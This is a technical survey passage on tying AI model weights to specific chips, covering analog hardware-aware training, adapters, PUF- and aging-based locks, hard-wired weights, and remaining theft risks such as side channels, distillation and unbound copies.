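Hardware-aware training is one of several methods for coping with imperfect chips. These methods differ in how much the developer has to know about each chip.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Same analog weights on every chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-aware training | error statistics for the type of chip | yes |
| Calibration | a few measurements of each chip | yes, with individual settings |
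| Digital adapter trained with random errors | error statistics for the type of chip | yes, with the same adapter |
| Digital adapter fine-tuned on the chip | each chip, for a short training run | yes, with individual adapters |
| Full retraining | each chip and the training data | no |

The statistics can include layout effects, such as interference between neighbouring lines and the voltage drop along the columns. Filippeschi and colleagues modelled both in software from measurements of their 16×16 array. They report that retraining with this model fully recovers the ideal network's accuracy on digits and small colour photographs. They prefer retraining to extensive calibration and more careful circuit design, which use energy and chip area.

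But retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) notes that one earlier project trained its analog language models on billions of tokens. Calibration takes much less computation. It sets the scale that translates weights into conductances, and the range of the converters that turn the crossbar's currents back into numbers. It can also correct a change that all cells share. For example, if every conductance has drifted down by 10%, the chip can divide its outputs by 0.9. This doesn't correct errors that differ from cell to cell.

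Karfakis and Gupta reduce the effect of those errors by changing how the array represents the weights. Suppose the largest weight in an array is 8, the chip stores it as a conductance of 25 microsiemens, and each cell is typically off by 1 microsiemens. Each weight is then typically off by 8/25 = 0.32. An orthogonal matrix, like those in LLA, can spread the 8 over four cells as 4, 4, 4 and −4. If no other weight in the array now exceeds 4 in magnitude, 25 microsiemens can represent 4 instead of 8, and the same physical error changes a weight by only 0.16. A digital circuit later undoes the mixing without changing the total size of the errors. The method also subtracts the average input beforehand and adds its contribution back digitally, so the analog circuit has less to compute.

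In a simulation of resistive memory one day after programming, this raised the accuracy of an image classifier from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% on digital hardware. The method trains no weights, so a developer could load a finished digital model onto any number of such chips.

### One solution for many optical chips

*Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* guarantees that a solution will work on every chip within a specified tolerance. These chips multiply by passing light through a mesh of interferometers. Each interferometer splits the light between two paths, shifts the phase of one by an adjustable angle θ and recombines them. Its two beam splitters should divide the light equally, but typical ones are off by 2%, which is enough to severely reduce a network's accuracy.

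If α and β are the error angles of the two beam splitters, a faulty interferometer can imitate a perfect one only for

2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|.

If the factory guarantees that neither angle exceeds ε, their sum and difference never exceed 2ε in size, so every interferometer can reach all settings from 4ε to π − 4ε. The developer trains the network once, using only this range. For splitting errors of up to 10%, the range is about 23° to 157° instead of 0° to 180°. At about 35%, the range shrinks to a single setting and the method stops working.

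Each chip still needs its own phase settings, but a short calculation from its measured errors can provide them, or the chip can configure itself. Neither method requires training data, and the chip performs exactly the same matrix multiplication as the trained network.

In simulations, two-layer networks trained this way classified handwritten digits and clothing as accurately as a mesh with extra beam splitters, at all error levels up to 35%. On the harder task of classifying Japanese characters, they stayed within 1% of that mesh up to an error level of 10% and then fell further behind. Restricting the network to what the worst chip can do can therefore reduce accuracy, but not at the error levels of current factories.

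Xu and colleagues came close to the same result without a guarantee. Sharpness-aware training with their simulated mesh in the loop produced weights that scored 96.1% on their own device and 95.2% on others, compared with 92.3% and 58.6% for ordinary fitted weights. Even weights trained without any device scored 94.1%. The portable weights were more accurate than the ordinary fitted weights were on their own device, so an owner would have gained no accuracy by using weights tied to one device.

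### Small digital adapters

Rewriting analog cells takes time and energy, and it introduces new programming errors. A low-rank adapter avoids this by leaving the analog weights alone and adding a small digital correction. For inputs X, the layer computes

XW + XAB,

where the crossbar multiplies by W and a digital processor multiplies by the thin matrices A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W.

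Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, trained A and B while random errors disturbed W. They simulated phase-change memory with a model based on measurements of a million cells. In their main experiment, they added errors of 6.7% to the weights and 4% to the converters. MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million weights, then scored 89.1 out of 100 on questions about short texts, compared with 89.2 for the digital version. After ten simulated years of drift, it scored 85.4. Full hardware-aware training gave a score of 85.1 after ten years and required adjusting 15 times as many weights.

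The amount of noise in training matters. With 2% noise, the score fell from 87.5 to 75.0 over the ten years. With 9%, it fell only from 87.4 to 85.2. With 12%, the network didn't learn at all.

On GLUE, a benchmark made up of other language tasks, the analog version averages 77.8 and the digital version 79.9 when one task is left out. With that task included, both average 78.8, but its scores of 86.9 for analog and 70.2 for digital presumably use different measures. On one of the smallest tasks, the analog version scored 52.9%, hardly better than guessing between two answers.

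This kind of adapter needs only the statistics of the errors, so the same adapter should work on every chip of that type. Li, Ferro and colleagues see it as a way to make Hinton's mortal computation easier to train.

A developer could instead fine-tune the adapter on one chip. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a step towards this, in which adapters for models with 1 and 8 billion weights are trained with noisy analog arithmetic and the updates are also stored in analog cells. An adapter tuned on one chip would correct some of that chip's errors, but it is too small to correct many. A 4,096 × 4,096 crossbar has 16.8 million independent errors, and a rank-8 adapter can cancel less than 1% of the sum of their squares. It can do better on the inputs that actually occur, since these tend to lie in fewer directions. Even so, a thief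 who discarded the adapter would still have the portable base model.

### How close do analog language models come to digital ones?

Most published results for language models come from simulations. Before 2026, the models were also small, typically with 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from real chips. The experiments used 16 flash-memory chips for the matrix multiplications and ordinary digital hardware for everything else.

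| Source | Model and task | Hardware | Digital | Analog, unadapted | Analog, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 16 real chips | 74.8% | 51.2% | not tested |
| Feng and colleagues | LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 16 real chips | 70.2% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, several benchmarks | simulation | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |
| Li, Ferro and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, average of nine benchmarks | simulation, 6.7% errors | 75.2% | 39.8% | 59.7% |
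| Li, Ferro and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | simulation, 3% errors | 85.1% with adapter | 38.0% | 70.7% |

The simulations make different assumptions, so the table can't show which remedy is best. Li, Ferro and colleagues reduced the errors to 3% for the maths problems because at 6.7% the model's first attempts were close to random, which left nothing for training to reinforce. Karfakis and Gupta's result is the most encouraging. Their model, which has 14 billion weights, scored 2.2 points below digital accuracy, but nobody has repeated the result on a chip.

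LLaDA withstands errors better than Llama-3 because Llama-3 generates one token at a time and can't change earlier tokens, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts with masked text and first fills in the positions where its predictions are most certain. Doubling the number of steps from 256 to 512 reduced the gap between digital and analog accuracy from 7.4 to 2.9 points, but also doubled the time and energy required. Some analog chips may therefore not need adapted weights if their owners choose a suitable model.

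Llama-3 lost 24 points when Feng and colleagues ran it on 16 real chips, using ordinary weights that they had not fitted to those chips. Any similar set of 16 chips should do about as badly, so the loss is not evidence of binding.

Hardware-aware training can make weights easier to move to other hardware, which a manufacturer of analog chips might not want. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate analog errors. The retrained models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. *Analog Foundation Models* also reports that the retrained models run well on low-precision digital hardware, so someone who stole the weights wouldn't need an analog chip.

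### How tolerance weakens the tie to one chip

The curvature formula also shows how strongly weights are tied to the chip they were fitted to. Weights that exactly cancel chip A's errors have a loss of L(W) there. On chip B, the remaining error D_B − D_A has twice the variance of either chip's errors, so the loss is higher by

½ · 2σ² Σ Hᵢᵢ = σ² Σ Hᵢᵢ.

This is exactly twice the penalty that hardware-aware training minimises. In the example with one weight, the loss rises by 0.5 when the sharp solution moves to another chip and by 0.05 when the flat one does. Reducing the curvature weakens the weights' tie to their chip in proportion. More precise manufacturing weakens it faster, since halving the errors reduces the difference to a quarter.

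Manufacturers have strong reasons to want one set of weights to work on many chips. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* calls it impractical to train a network separately for each of millions of devices. Xu and colleagues likewise consider dependence on one device a major drawback, because companies usually train a model once and then distribute it. A developer who wanted to keep weights tied to one chip would have to give up the savings from training only once and work against the direction of most research in the field.

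### Could a network tolerate noise but not another chip?

A bound model has to tolerate its own chip's read noise, so the developer would want a network that is insensitive to noise but sensitive to fixed variation. Ordinary noise training does not produce such a network. Li, Ferro and colleagues trained networks with errors that changed at every step, and the networks also tolerated programming errors, which stay the same until the chip rewrites its cells. Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in diffusion models and found no systematic difference, at equal strength, between keeping the same errors throughout and drawing new ones at every step.

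The developer could still exploit the difference in size between read noise and fixed errors. Suppose read noise changes each weight by τ = 0.01, while fixed errors have size σ = 0.05. With a curvature of 200, noise raises the loss on the authorised chip by ½ · 200 · 0.01² = 0.01. Moving to another chip raises it by 200 · 0.05² = 0.5, or 50 times as much. In general, the ratio is 2σ²/τ². The developer can increase it by reading every cell several times and averaging, which reduces the noise but not the fixed errors. Averaging four readings halves τ but takes about four times as long.

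The training objective could resemble the one for the soft locks:

E_N[L(W + D_A + N)] + λ(ε − E_{D,N}[L(W + D + N)])².

Here N is read noise, and ε is now the target loss on other chips. The first term keeps the network accurate on chip A despite the noise. The second pushes the loss on randomly drawn chips towards the target. None of the studies above trained a network this way, so the accuracy of such a network is unknown. In the example, raising the loss on other chips to 2.3, the loss from random guessing among ten categories, would take a curvature of about 900. Noise would then raise the loss on the authorised chip by only about 0.04. But the formula holds only for small errors, and a real network may lose accuracy with that much curvature.

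Slow changes in the authorised chip are a more serious obstacle, because repeated readings don't remove them. On Xu and colleagues' optical chip, the accuracy of the ordinary, sharp weights fell from 80% to 7% as the temperature changed between 21 and 23 °C. The flat weights lost little accuracy and still scored 91% at a room temperature of 20 °C without temperature control. A deliberately sharp network would need a very stable chip or frequent refitting.

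Programming errors cause a similar problem. If they are as large as the device variation, reloading a backup file on the authorised chip does as much damage as moving it to another chip, and the owner has to fit the weights again.

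## Can physical variation or hard-wired weights serve as a lock?

Physical differences between chips can lock a model in two ways. A chip can derive a key from the differences and use it to decrypt the weights, or it can compute with the differences directly, so that the weights are correct only on that chip. The first method requires the chip to derive the same key every time. The second works as a lock only if the differences are too large for a network to tolerate and too hard for an attacker to measure.

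### A crossbar that makes its own key

*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) uses one crossbar of resistive memory both to produce the key and to run the network. Voltage pulses switch each cell between a low resistance of about 1.6 kilohms and a high resistance that averages 66 kilohms.

To make a key, the chip applies a pulse that switches about half the cells to low resistance. Small differences between the cells determine which ones switch. The developer then sends a challenge, which is a pattern of voltages for the rows. A circuit turns the current in each column into a 0 or a 1, and these bits are the key. The developer encrypts the weights with it and sends them to the user together with the challenge. To run the model, the chip repeats the pulse and the challenge, recovers the key and decrypts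 the weights. It then writes the weights into the same crossbar, overwriting the pattern that produced the key.

This avoids the need for a separate PUF circuit, and nobody can read the key pattern while the model is running. But resistive memory keeps its contents without power, so the decrypted weights stay in the crossbar until something erases them. *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) warns that an attacker who reads them out can clone the model into counterfeit chips.

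A more basic difficulty is that the pulse has to switch the same cells every time to reproduce the key, but Singh and colleagues also use it to generate true random numbers, for which it should switch different cells each time. If a cell's switching voltage varies a tenth as much between attempts as it does between cells, about 4.5% of the cells would switch differently the second time. Each key bit depends on a whole column, so roughly 14% of the key bits would be wrong. If the two kinds of variation were equally large, about 39% of the key bits would be wrong, and the key would be nearly useless.

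Singh and colleagues report that responses were 100% repeatable without error correction and differed by 47.78% between devices, but they don't say whether they repeated the pulse or only the reading. It is also unclear whether the crossbar was physical or simulated. They tested one multiplication on a 16×16 crossbar, not a complete network, and give no results for temperature or ageing. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that many such PUF designs rest on simulations or tests of single devices, and that fewer have been measured on finished chips under heat, ageing and repeated use.

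*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* proposes a similar PUF that compares the currents of two columns, and stresses that the number of possible challenges grows exponentially with the number of rows. But the responses are still predictable. If the two columns have conductances g₁ and g₂, the response to a challenge v only shows whether (g₁ − g₂) · v is positive, so an attacker who sees enough responses can estimate g₁ − g₂ with a simple linear classifier and predict the rest. The chip should therefore never reveal its responses after enrolment.

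### Ageing chips on purpose

In *Older and Wiser*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) create physical variation deliberately. Their accelerator computes inside SRAM arrays. Each cell stores a weight of +1 or −1 and raises or lowers its column's voltage by a small step, so the column adds up the products of weights and inputs. Applying a high voltage ages a cell's transistors, making them harder to switch on. In simulation, 15 days at 2.0 volts raised a transistor's switching threshold by about 0.5 volts, roughly doubling it. An aged cell still holds its bit but contributes less to the sum.

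Suppose four cells store +1, +1, −1 and +1, and all the inputs are 1. A fresh column gives 2. If the first two cells are aged and contribute only 24% of their normal voltage, the column gives 0.24 + 0.24 − 1 + 1 = 0.48. The manufacturer ages a random selection of cells, the developer reads out the pattern, and a GPU fine-tunes the network for it by minimising

L_a − λL_u,

where L_a is the network's error on the aged chip and L_u its error on ordinary hardware. Unlike the objective that Clifford and colleagues used for their soft locks, this one sets no target for L_u, so λ has to be small enough to keep the second term from taking over.

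With λ = 0.05 and more than 20% of the cells aged, an image classifier kept its original accuracy on the aged chip and did no better than guessing on ordinary hardware. With λ = 0 and few aged cells, it worked about equally well on both. So at low levels of ageing, the lock comes mostly from the training. On tasks with ten categories, five kinds of network reached nearly their original accuracy on authorised chips and about 10% on other hardware. All these results come from simulations, and nobody has yet aged a real chip this way.

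The scheme adds no circuits, so it doesn't slow down inference or use more power. But each chip has to spend days or weeks under stress at the factory, and the finished chip runs other models poorly. With half the cells aged, a network that had not been adapted dropped to about 10% accuracy.

Further ageing seems to be a minor problem. Lin and colleagues simulated ten years of continuous use at 1.2 volts and 50 °C, which raised the threshold voltage by 11 millivolts and reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. They didn't test how accuracy changes with temperature. A transistor's threshold voltage typically shifts by about a millivolt per degree, so warming the chip by 30 °C could shift it more than the ten years of simulated use did. But warming shifts all the cells in the same direction, so calibration might correct much of the change.

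An attacker who can load weights and read the column outputs can measure the ageing pattern directly, so the paper's estimate of 2^1,048,576 attempts for about a million cells is far too optimistic. The attacker can store +1 in every cell and activate one row at a time. A fresh cell gives 1, while an aged one gives 0.24, which the chip rounds down to 0. With 64 columns per array, reading the arrays one after another takes only 16,384 readings. Lin and colleagues assume that the chip's interface prevents this, but the developer needs some access of this kind to read the pattern.

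### Scrambled weights in multi-level cells

A multi-level memory cell stores more than one bit by distinguishing several levels of charge or resistance. A cell with four levels, for example, stores two bits. *Cross-Layer Security Through Multi-Level Cell Memories* (Tobar, Nassar and Henkel) uses such cells to protect weights in memory outside the accelerator. The weights are stored in encoded form, and logic on the accelerator decodes them, so someone who copies the memory gets only the encoded version. If every accelerator has the same logic, the encoding binds the model to a type of chip. Binding it to a single chip would also require a secret unique to that chip.

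The scheme leaves the network and its training unchanged. The paper's abstract calls the added delay negligible, but gives no number and no results for accuracy, temperature or ageing. Ageing could matter because the level in a memory cell drifts over time, and the chip may then mistake it for the next level. Scrambling the order of the levels could make these ordinary errors more harmful. If four levels represent 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, such a mistake changes the value by 1, but if an encoding rearranged them as 2, 0, 3 and 1, it would change the value by 2 or 3.

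Reported overheads are modest for related designs that compute inside memory. *A Lightweight PUF-Based Weights Obfuscation Technique for Secure In-Memory AI Inference* (2025) reports less than 3% extra chip area. In *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated one crossbar protected by a keyed reordering and another with watermark columns. Each added less than 10% to area, delay and power.

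### A layer that exists on only one chip

The most direct test of physical variation as a lock comes from Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*. They leave one layer of a network untrained, let the chip's manufacturing differences set that layer's weights, and train the other layers to compensate for them.

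The flash cells sit in vertical strings, and small manufacturing differences between strings affect how easily their cells erase. A weak erase pulse therefore clears about half the cells in a layer and leaves the others nearly untouched. The resulting pattern differs between chips in 48.7% of positions, close to the ideal of 50%. When the network is idle, the chip hides the pattern by programming all the cells to the same state. Another weak erase pulse restores the pattern.

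Park and colleagues measured cells on commercial chips from the manufacturer SK hynix and used the measurements to simulate the network. On heartbeat recordings in five categories, the network reached about 80% accuracy with its own chip's layer and about 20% with another chip's. An ordinary trained network did slightly better than 80% because the protected network was trained with a method that passes signals only forwards. With standard training, the protected network matched the ordinary one.

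The layer's position was crucial. As the first hidden layer, it scrambled the input before the network could learn much from it. As the third, it barely protected the model, because the two trained layers before it had already done most of the processing. Only the second position combined high accuracy with a large accuracy loss on other chips. Even in that position, a version that used the cells as a lookup table of 0s and 1s, instead of as weights, was a poor lock.

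Repeatedly hiding and revealing the pattern wears out the cells and slowly increases their conductance. To limit the damage, the researchers changed how cells represent weights, and accuracy on handwritten digits then stayed stable for 10,000 cycles. That many cycles would last 27 years at one a day, but less than three hours at one a second. The researchers don't report accuracy at different temperatures.

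This lock is much stronger than ordinary variation because the differences are as large as the weights. It also keeps one layer out of the file. A thief with training data could still train a new layer to replace it, much as with an encrypted layer. Park and colleagues measured accuracy after the transfer without retraining, so their result is little evidence of how well the lock resists this attack.

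### The file is a noisy copy

Ordinary analog variation is much smaller. A file fitted to chip A holds W − D_A, and the chip's own errors, D_A, turn it back into the ideal weights W. An exact digital machine has no such errors, so it runs the file as a noisy copy of W. In the earlier example, a thief's outputs would be off by 20% on an ordinary GPU, compared with 28% on a second analog chip.

For comparison, rounding the ideal weights in that example to 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 (4 bits) gives a typical error of 14% of a typical weight. Rounding to eight values (3 bits) gives 29%. The noise in the stolen file falls between these two errors. Many networks run acceptably with 4-bit weights, so some stolen files might work reasonably well without repair.

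Fine-tuning could improve the rest if the thief has suitable data or can query the working model. Near a good solution, each training step multiplies an error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. With η = 0.004 and h = 200, only a fifth of the error remains after one step and less than 1% after three. With h = 2, almost all of the error remains, but an error of the same size adds only a hundredth as much to the loss. Training therefore removes the most harmful errors first, and the thief doesn't need to recover W exactly.

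This reasoning fails if the errors are so large that the file is no longer near a good solution, as with the flash layer. A developer can also train the network to fail on digital hardware, as Lin and colleagues did. Their assumed attacker has no training data, so they didn't test whether retraining would undo the damage. Clifford and colleagues used a similar objective for their soft locks, and a few passes of retraining often broke them.

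A thief with files for several chips may not need any data. If the developer started from the same W each time and changed it only to cancel each chip's errors, averaging n files shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. Four files would reduce it from 20% to 10%, and a hundred files to 2%. A manufacturer that sells the same model on thousands of individually fitted devices would be particularly vulnerable to this attack.

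### Measuring the chip removes the lock

An attacker with the chip can also measure the weights it actually computes with. If they apply an input to only one row of the crossbar, the column outputs give that row's effective weights. A crossbar with 1,000 rows takes 1,000 readings, or 100,000 if the attacker averages 100 readings per row to reduce noise. Borders and colleagues tested 20,000 cells in about two minutes. At that rate, a million cells would take less than two hours.

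The result is W, apart from a small measurement error, and it runs on any digital machine. Subtracting the file from this result also gives D_A. The attacker can then add D_A to every later model the developer fits to the same chip, without measuring again.

A chip could block such measurements by hiding the results of individual layers and rejecting inputs that its owner hasn't approved. But the lock would then depend on those access controls, and a developer who trusts them could use them to guard an ordinary key instead.

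### How variation differs from a cryptographic key

A key hides the weights from anyone who lacks it, whereas variation only blurs them. If weights and errors both follow bell curves, each number in the file reveals

½log₂(1 + 0.25²/0.05²) ≈ 2.35 bits

about the ideal weight. Exclusive-or with a truly random keystream reveals none. To reduce the leak to 0.01 bits, the errors would have to be more than eight times as large as the weights, and the authorised chip would have to cancel them almost perfectly. Analog cells are hardly precise enough for that.

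Manufacturing errors offer little protection as a lock because an attacker doesn't have to guess them all. The errors of a million cells may contain more entropy than any AES key, but someone who knows 90% of them has a model that works nearly as well as the original. With 90% of an AES key, they would have only noise until they found the rest. A chip's errors are also harder to replace than a key if they leak. Variation is more useful as the source of a key, with a fuzzy extractor to correct the readings and a standard cipher to hide the weights.

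### Weights cast in silicon

Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip's transistors. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that TSMC made the company's first chip, HC1, in a 6-nanometre process. HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator and gives its transistor count as around 53 billion, or between six and seven per weight.

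In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says HC1 produces 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. He describes this as nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. Taalas measured its own chip, and the comparison isn't quite like for like because HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next generation is to use a standard 4-bit format.

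Users can change the model's context length and add low-rank adapters, but they can't replace the model. Bajic says that Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. He announced a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform and a larger, frontier model on its successor, HC2. In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to combine Taalas's technology with AMD's GPUs (AMD, 2026). *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the purchase has since closed for up to $2.9 billion and that AMD hasn't named the products that will use the technology.

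Hard-wiring ties the chip to the model, but the model can still run on other hardware. For example, anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and run it on a GPU. If the model were secret, the developer would still have the original file, and would need it to train a successor or make the next chip. The manufacturing data would also have to contain the weights, so a thief could steal them from there too.

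Hard-wiring the weights offers some protection in the data centre. An administrator who breaks into the server finds no file of base weights to copy, as long as the chip has no function for reading them out. Someone who steals the chip would have to take it apart and examine billions of tiny structures to recover the weights, although they could still run the model on it. The chip's speed makes it easier to distil the model. At 17,000 tokens per second, one user could collect almost 1.5 billion tokens of training data in a day.

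## What does binding leave unprotected, and where would it still be useful?

Binding protects only the bound file, and only when somebody loads it into an unauthorised chip. A thief can still look for another copy, use an authorised chip, or imitate the model without touching its weights. Every method of binding shares these gaps, whether it relies on a cipher, a secret shuffle or an analog chip's flaws.

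### Copies that nobody has bound

A developer can bind the finished model only after training it, and training leaves behind unbound checkpoints, test versions and backups. *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting weights in data centres, mentions that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to move them into data centres.

To steal such a copy, an attacker needs access to the developer's systems but no chip. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. An insider can leak weights with little more effort than uploading a file. Clifford and colleagues mention the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which Meta gave only to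 users who accepted its terms.

Developers could bind the weights earlier by encrypting every checkpoint as soon as the training cluster saves it. That still wouldn't protect the know-how behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal that know-how.

### Misuse on an authorised chip

Binding restricts which chips can run a model but not what people do with it. Without attacking the binding, a customer with an authorised chip can ask a bound model for help with a crime, and so can anyone who takes over that customer's account.

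If the customer can also fine-tune the model, its safety training may not last. Clifford and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning weakens the safety of language models even when users don't intend it. This takes only a fine-tuning run, which is about one GPU-hour for small networks like those in Clifford and colleagues' experiments and more for large language models.

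A developer can reduce this risk by including a filter in the approved software, so that the key server refuses any machine without the filter. This works only if the customer can't get the decrypted weights out of the approved software.

### Theft of the chip along with the weights

A thief who steals an authorised machine doesn't have to break the binding. A key server can refuse the machine's next request, but if the key is in the chip, the thief only needs to switch the machine on. A skilled thief may also extract the weights with physical attacks that are outside confidential computing's threat model.

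A secure enclosure would make extraction harder. *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes enclosures with a fine conductive mesh in the wall. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the chip then erases its keys. The mesh could also serve as a PUF, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key itself. But generating a key this way might take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure would need other sensors.

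When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. These enclosures protect small cryptographic processors. An enclosure for NVIDIA's B200 would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

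### Leakage during computation

A working chip leaks information about its data through its power use, radio emissions and computation time, which security researchers call side channels. Side channels can give an attacker information about intermediate results, whereas a query shows only the final answer. With that information, the attacker may be able to work out the weights a few at a time.

In *SoK*, their survey of attacks on neural network hardware and defences against them, Potluri and Koushanfar judge hardware attacks to be many orders of magnitude more powerful than attacks through queries alone. The attacker needs physical access, probes and an oscilloscope, or sometimes only needs to share a cloud GPU with the target. Side channels account for 54% of the work they surveyed.

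However, 64% of that work concerns processors that run one operation at a time, such as the small chips in fitness trackers. An accelerator runs many multiplications in parallel, which mixes their signals, and a large model has billions of weights to recover. The evidence that side channels threaten weights is therefore strong for small devices but much thinner for data-centre accelerators. Potluri and Koushanfar treat this as a gap in the research, not a sign that accelerators are safe.

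Encrypting the memory wouldn't close this gap, because the chip would still multiply with decrypted weights. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would also take computing work equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity.

### Distillation, and an attempt to trace it

Distillation needs only query access, and it can take less training than the original model did. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small image networks with 30 passes through the training data, compared with 50 for the original. The copies were often smaller too, so each pass took less computation. In one experiment, the copy had about a ninth as many weights as the original.

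Lyu and colleagues don't try to prevent this. They want the owner to be able to tell which authorised device a copy came from. Each device has a PUF key, and it uses the key to shift the model's logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each category. If zᵢ is the score for category i and kᵢ is a bit of the key, the device returns

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + ε(1 − 2kᵢ),

so a key bit of 0 raises the score by ε and a 1 lowers it by ε. Suppose the scores are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the key is 011 and ε is 0.1. The device returns 4.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The first category still wins, but a copy trained on these scores learns the shifts as well.

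If the owner later finds a suspicious model, they send it test inputs and subtract the original model's scores from the suspicious model's scores. A small neural network estimates the key bits from the differences, and the owner looks for the registered key that differs from this estimate in the fewest bits. The table shows how often this method identified the wrong device.

| Original and copy | Wrong device, weak shift | Wrong device, stronger shift | Copy's accuracy without shift | Copy's accuracy with stronger shift |
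|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to convolutional network, 20 categories | 44% (ε = 0.05) | 0% (ε = 0.10) | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional network to transformer, 20 categories | 50% (ε = 0.05) | 0% (ε = 0.09) | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Convolutional network to a smaller one, 50 categories | 45% (ε = 0.02) | 0% (ε = 0.05) | 52.4% | 53.2% |

The results show that a fixed pattern in the scores can survive distillation in small image networks, even when the copy has a different architecture. But the experiments didn't test whether the method can identify devices, because all the keys came from a single programmable chip. Lyu and colleagues measured 1,024 PUF bits on it at 25 °C and cut them into shorter keys, for example 20 keys of 50 bits. They acknowledge that keys made this way reveal little about differences between chips. With so few candidates, the nearest key can be the right one even when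 the recovered key has many errors.

The PUF also contributes little to the result. The owner has to keep a list of all the keys anyway, and a random number stored in each device would leave the same kind of pattern.

A large fleet would need longer keys. In this scheme, a network with ten categories can hold ten bits, enough for at most 1,024 devices. Lyu and colleagues can fit three bits into each score by using eight different shifts, but reliable tracing then required ε = 0.4, and the copies' accuracy became erratic.

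Removing the fingerprint may be easier than the paper suggests. In a test with an encoder, a network that summarises images as lists of numbers, tracing still succeeded 100% of the time after 50 more training passes on the same kind of images. The same amount of training on different images reduced this to about 90%. Lyu and colleagues argue that so much retraining would make the theft nearly as expensive as honest development. But the shift is the same for every input, so an attacker could obscure it by adding a random constant shift of their own. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, but it would probably barely reduce accuracy, since the first copy in the table still scored 70.8% with a shift two and a half times as large as it needed. Training only on the winning category, without the scores, would also remove most of the pattern.

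### Should a customer get the model or just its answers?

The main alternative to binding a model that customers use is to keep it on the developer's servers and send customers only its answers.

| Gap | Bound weights on the customer's device | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound original | open | open |
| Misuse | open, and hard for the developer to notice | open, but the developer can filter and log requests |
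| Chip and weights together | the customer already has both | a thief has to get into the data centre |
| Leakage during computation | the customer can measure the chip at leisure | an attacker needs access to the building or a shared GPU |
| Distillation | open, with as many queries as the chip can answer | open, but the developer can limit queries |

Remote serving is at least as safe in every row, so a developer who can serve a model remotely and cares mainly about secrecy should do so. But the developer then has to pay for all the computing, and customers can't use the model offline. A car can't wait for a connection before it brakes, and a hospital may not be allowed to send its scans elsewhere. In such cases, the realistic alternative to binding is to ship ordinary weights with a licence agreement. Binding is clearly better than that, because it stops casual copying and forces a serious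 thief to attack the hardware. That may be enough protection for a model that its maker will replace in a year or two, but not for one that would be dangerous if stolen.

### What does RAND recommend for frontier weights?

The most valuable weights belong to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for them. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly withstand the most capable states. According to SecurityWeek, the report calls for hardware that stores weights encrypted, decrypts them for inference, and never releases the decrypted weights. It also calls for completely isolated networks for training and research. It estimates that such measures could take five years, until 2029, and describes protecting internet-connected models against the strongest attackers as "currently not feasible".

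This hardware recommendation resembles binding by encryption. NVIDIA's confidential computing already implements part of it, but the CPU also handles the decrypted weights.

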